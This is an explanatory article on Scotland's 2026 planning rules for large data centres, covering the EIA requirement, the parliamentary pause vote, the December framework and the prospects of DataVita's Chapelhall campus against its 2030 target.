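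An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a project's likely significant effects on the environment that the developer must submit before a decision on the application. Until September, councils judged case by case whether a data centre needed one. In the Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026), Hannah Mary Goodlad, the public finance minister, made an EIA compulsory for data centres above 50 MW and said this would create "a level playing field for developers". Business Quarter's *Scotland pauses hyperscale data centre decisions* (2026) gave the start date as 17 September.

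Kat Jones of APRS credited the government's announcement to an email campaign that the charity had launched only a week earlier. *Celebrating a big win and planning what comes next* (Jones, 2026) reports that 508 people wrote to members of the Scottish Parliament. The emails may have brought the announcement forward, but the government had developed the direction with input from its science advisory council, so it had probably started work on it before the campaign began.

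### What Parliament voted for on 16 September

The Scottish Greens opened the debate that afternoon by proposing "the introduction of a moratorium on planning applications for new hyperscale data centres". Other parties replaced the Greens' text, but a Scottish Labour amendment restored a softer version of the pause. According to Friends of the Earth Scotland's *Making sense of the Scottish Parliament vote on data centres* (2026), the SNP, Labour and the Liberal Democrats voted for the amended text, the Conservatives and Reform voted against it, and the Greens abstained.

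*Parliament votes to pause data centre applications until guidance is in place* (Jones, 2026) contains the agreed text. Parliament called for national planning guidance and said it believed "no decisions on planning or consenting" should be made until the guidance was complete. It gave the government up to 12 months to publish the full guidance, which could have extended the pause to September 2027. Goodlad promised the guidance by the end of 2026.

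A vote of this kind expresses Parliament's opinion but does not change planning law. Councils still had a duty to decide applications, and developers could still appeal after four months. Ministers could have made the pause binding by calling in the applications or directing councils not to grant permission. Friends of the Earth Scotland reported that, in the days after the vote, ministers said only that approvals before Christmas were "unlikely" and would not use their powers to guarantee that there would be none.

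This mattered most at Larbert, near Falkirk, where the council was due to decide on a hyperscale data centre by 4 October. Stop Climate Chaos Scotland wrote that the delay appeared to depend on a voluntary agreement between the developer and the council.

It was also unclear which projects the vote covered, because Parliament used the word "hyperscale" throughout its motion but asked the government to define it. In its March letter, Stop Climate Chaos Scotland had applied the term to data centres that need more than 200 MW, which would exclude DV4. The government's two directions apply to data centres of 50 MW or more.

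### What each side wants

The Scottish Government supports some large data centres, subject to conditions. In August, Goodlad spoke of balancing jobs and investment against energy, climate and local concerns, and said in the Scottish Government's *Data centre planning direction* that it was "essential to secure public benefits" from them. Other ministers have been keener. Stephen Flynn, the economy secretary, urged Scotland in early December to "recognise the opportunity". The Greens complained that Alyn Smith, the innovation minister, had compared opponents to people who would have rejected the lightbulb as a "dangerous anti-candle device".

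The Greens accept that Scotland needs some data centres, such as those for health research, but object to the number and size of the current proposals. Patrick Harvie, their economy spokesperson, wants the government to publish the proposals' combined impact instead of assessing "each application in isolation".

Stop Climate Chaos Scotland wants a public consultation and an independent study of the effects on the grid and Scotland's climate targets before anyone approves a large data centre. It also asked the government to confirm that councils would still make the decision "even within AI Growth Zones". The Greens say the government refused to run a full consultation on the guidance. A parliamentary committee sent ministers its initial findings in early December, according to Scottish Legal News' *Holyrood committee sets out concerns over data centres*.

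The industry's main concern is being able to predict the outcome. techUK presented the August direction as closer national oversight and reassured developers that notification was "not the same as" call-in. CMS advised investors to check a project's planning status and energy supply much earlier than before.

Harvie's point about combined impact seems to me the strongest in the debate, because Scotland's grid can easily absorb one 120 MW building, but 24 large campuses would be hard to absorb. Councils cannot settle how many data centres the country should have by judging individual applications.

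An EIA helps a little because it must cover the combined effects of a project and others nearby, but it doesn't set a national limit.

### Which Chapelhall buildings have permission

| Project | Power | Planning position on 8 December 2026 | Above 50 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DV1 expansion | 16 MW more, 40 MW in total | Approved by December 2025 | No |
| DV3 | Roughly 25–45 MW (estimate) | Approved in January 2026 | Probably not |
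| DV4 | About 120 MW | Application for permission in principle; call-in expected | Yes |
| DV6 | Not published | Early stage | Unknown |
| Rest of the campus | Up to about 300 MW, including DV6 | No known permission | Depends on each building |

The new rules do not affect the DV1 expansion or DV3. A public authority can revoke a planning permission, but it normally has to pay compensation, and nobody has proposed revoking one here.

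DV4 is more than twice the threshold size. Scottish Construction Now reported the application on 2 September, about two weeks before the EIA direction took effect, which created legal doubt about whether the direction covered it. Goodlad told Parliament that the requirement covered existing applications, and the Labour MP Scott Arthur repeated this in *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains* (2026). Stop Climate Chaos Scotland pointed out that the direction refers only to new applications, and asked for written confirmation. It is unclear whether DataVita had already prepared an EIA for DV4. If it hadn't, the work could take many months, because wildlife surveys have to follow the seasons.

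DataVita might be able to avoid the rules by dividing the campus into smaller applications. The August direction defines a data centre as "a proposed structure, or part of a structure", and has no rule for adding neighbouring buildings together. Two 45 MW buildings in separate applications would therefore seem to avoid automatic notification, although they would use 90 MW between them. In a real example, the council separately approved the DV1 expansion and DV3, which together add around 40 to 60 MW.

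Keeping each building below the 50 MW threshold would bring limited advantage. The threshold counts all the electricity available to a building, including for cooling, so at DV4's efficiency target a data centre with just over 40 MW of computers would exceed it. Below 50 MW, the council must still consider whether a project needs an EIA, and courts disapprove of developers who split a project to avoid one. Dividing 300 MW this way would also take at least six more buildings. There is no sign that DataVita is trying to split its project, as it applied for DV4 at full size.

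The new rules do not address local campaigners' complaint that there has been no single decision on the whole campus. Protesters gathered at the DV4 site on 20 September, four days after the parliamentary vote.

### The December framework and the 2030 target

Goodlad announced the new National Data Centre Framework on 8 December. Large data centres will have to use only renewable or low-carbon energy and avoid prime farmland and areas at risk of flooding, according to BriefTea. Goodlad expected this to "significantly limit the number" of large data centres (see also Holyrood, *Government moves to ‘significantly limit’ large-scale data centres*, 2026).

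The farmland rule may not affect DataVita much, because most of Scotland's prime farmland is in the east. The energy rule could affect it more, depending on what "low-carbon" means. The term might include ordinary Scottish grid power, which comes partly from wind and nuclear stations, or it might require a direct supply, which DataVita has not built. If ministers accept certificates, DV4 should meet the rule easily.

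Ministers also said they would call in all live applications, which presumably include DV4. The decision would then pass from North Lanarkshire Council, which supports the growth zone in principle, to ministers, who also decide on large wind farms. This could help connect the two parts of DataVita's plan. For example, ministers could approve DV4 on condition that it opens only once a set amount of new wind or solar power is running.

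The autumn pause probably didn't delay DV4, since the council's four months would have lasted until about the start of January anyway. A call-in is likely to delay it much more. If ministers approve DV4 at the end of 2027, DataVita needs six months to get the detailed design approved, and construction takes two years, DV4 would open in the middle of 2030, at least a year later than the most optimistic estimate.

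DataVita could conceivably still meet the growth zone programme's 2028 deadline for full planning consent if it applied for the remaining buildings in 2027 and ministers decided quickly. It looks very unlikely to have all 500 MW of data centres open by 2030, because it would have to build about 300 MW in the two years after getting permission, while also building DV4. If ministers refused DV4 and the later buildings, Chapelhall would have about 65 to 85 MW, or roughly 15% of the planned campus.
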